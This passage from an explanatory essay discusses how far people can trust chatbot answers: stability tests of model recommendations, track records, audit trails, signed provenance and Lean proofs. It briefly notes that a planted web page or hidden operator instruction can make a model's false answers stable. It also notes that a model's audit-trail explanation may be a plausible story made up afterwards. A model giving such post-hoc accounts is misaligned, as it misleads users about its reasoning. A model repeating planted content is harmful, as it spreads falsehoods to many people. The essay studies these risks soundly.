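| 1 | The wording, but not the decision | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| 2 | The situation becomes more specific | Ask about engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The situation becomes broader or shifts to a related one | Ask about high-school students | Basic Warrant |

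A recommendation that survives every test gets Strong Warrant, where "warrant" means how widely the recommendation is supported. If the model recommends a laptop for college students but a tablet for art students, its advice isn't bad, but a student needs to know which group she is in before following it.

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions with seven models, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the variations. GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, received No Warrant on 81. The test is strict, because a model fails a tier if it changes its preference even once. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of changing it at least once in ten attempts.

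They then compared the categories with human opinion by asking about 21 people per question to choose between the two options. People tended to agree with each other more when the model's recommendation had a higher category. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 and was statistically significant for six of the seven models. But agreement among people is a poor measure of whether an answer is true. People split almost evenly on the factual question of whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while both Claude models received Strong Warrant on it.

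Vardi and Sedoc also tested six models on 40 further questions, which give better evidence because experts had written or reviewed them and assigned each to a category in advance. The certificate matched the experts' category for 60% of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, but for only 30% with GPT-4.1 nano. Putting every question in No Warrant would have matched 25%. On the 30 questions where the experts had named a better option, every recommendation that the certificate rated above No Warrant agreed with the experts. This is encouraging, although the experts had picked questions on which they could give a clear verdict.

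The certificate also detects some misplaced confidence. Two models gave answers with a stated confidence of 100% on whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Both models' answers changed when the question was repeated or reworded. So repeated questioning is more useful than Magnus suggests, at least for exposing answers that depend on chance or wording.

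### Why a stable answer can be false

Passing the tests is less informative than failing them. Vardi and Sedoc point out that no certificate can cover every reasonable variation, and that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything it recommends. A model that had learned a false date for the Forth Bridge would give it every time, no matter how Ruth phrased the question.

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones stay the same under repeated questioning. An answer that stays the same is then about 92% likely to be right. But if a hidden instruction or a planted page makes the wrong answers just as stable as the right ones, an answer that stays the same is only 80% likely to be right, the same as any other answer. This kind of test is therefore worst at detecting an operator's hidden instructions, which affect the most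 people.

Vardi and Sedoc base their idea partly on safety, which is easy to confuse with stability. A belief is safe if it stays true in similar situations, but a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same. To infer safety from a certificate, the reader also needs some reason to think the original answer was right.

### Track records and audit trails

A good track record can be a reason to accept an AI system's output. Durán and Formanek defend the use of opaque systems in science on grounds of reliability, a view called computational reliabilism. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) extend this view to people who make predictions with an AI system's help, such as a doctor diagnosing skin lesions. They treat reliability as a matter of degree and look for several kinds of evidence for it, including past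 performance and how well the institution using the system trains and supervises its staff.

One such piece of evidence is that the doctor and the system have done better together than either did alone. If *L* is the rate of error on a set of past cases, this means that

*L*(together) < min(*L*(doctor), *L*(system)).

One way to check an AI system is to see whether a doctor and the system together make fewer errors than either does alone. A doctor who is wrong 20% of the time and a system that is wrong 15% of the time meet this condition if they are wrong 10% of the time together. But they would also meet it with error rates of 45% and 40% alone and 38% together, which no patient should find acceptable. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as only one indicator among several.

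They also note that nobody can calculate these rates without knowing the right answers, which the doctor doesn't have when she makes the diagnosis. She relies on a track record instead of checking the case in front of her. That works well if new cases resemble old ones, but when a source can be steered, somebody may be trying to make the new cases different. A chatbot might pass thousands of tests on local history in the spring and then repeat a page that a stranger planted in June.

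Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to combine records of this kind with checks on particular answers. They want AI systems to demonstrate competence in each field in expert-supervised tests before companies deploy the systems widely. The systems should also show intellectual virtues, such as admitting the limits of what they know and revising their claims when the evidence changes. The researchers define these virtues by behaviour, so a system could have them without beliefs or motives.

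Their requirement of falsifiability comes closest to what Lean provides. A system should be able to give an audit trail for a claim, showing its evidence, the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would show the claim to be wrong. Leila could then see that her chatbot had found two dates for the bridge and why it chose 1890. But a person has to read the trail, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that people may ignore long explanations or rely on the system too much because of them. The explanation may also be a plausible story the model produced afterwards. A Lean proof avoids this problem because the kernel checks the proof itself, not an account of how the model found it.

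Finally, Marchal and colleagues propose signed digital records of provenance that show who or what produced content and under whose authority. These could make sampling more useful. If two chatbots had paraphrased the same planted page, the records might show that their agreement came from a single source. Marchal and colleagues concede that the records don't show whether the content is true. A stranger could put a genuine signature on his invented history of the bridge. The records could also expose people to surveillance, and honest writers who didn't use them might come under suspicion.

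### What the checker relies on

Each of these methods still requires the reader to rely on something. Ruth can check the bridge's date in a railway history, but then she relies on its author, who relied on other records. Coady made much the same point about checking one person's word against another's. With the reliance certificate, she relies on the model that wrote the variations as well as the one that answered them. If she consults a track record, she relies on the people who compiled it.

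She can still benefit greatly from relying on a different source if the people who could steer the original answer can't steer the new source. Daniel can't change a printed book by insisting, and nobody can change Lean's kernel by planting a web page. A second chatbot that searches the same web offers much less protection, even if its developer is honest.

Checking can also change the kind of trust involved. A mathematician who runs a Lean proof and can read the theorem's statement needs only object trust in the kernel. Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis is true have never run the code and couldn't read the statement. They rely on the mathematicians who have done both, so they are still learning from testimony. But those mathematicians work for many different institutions, and anyone who misreported the result could expect someone else to run the proof and find out.
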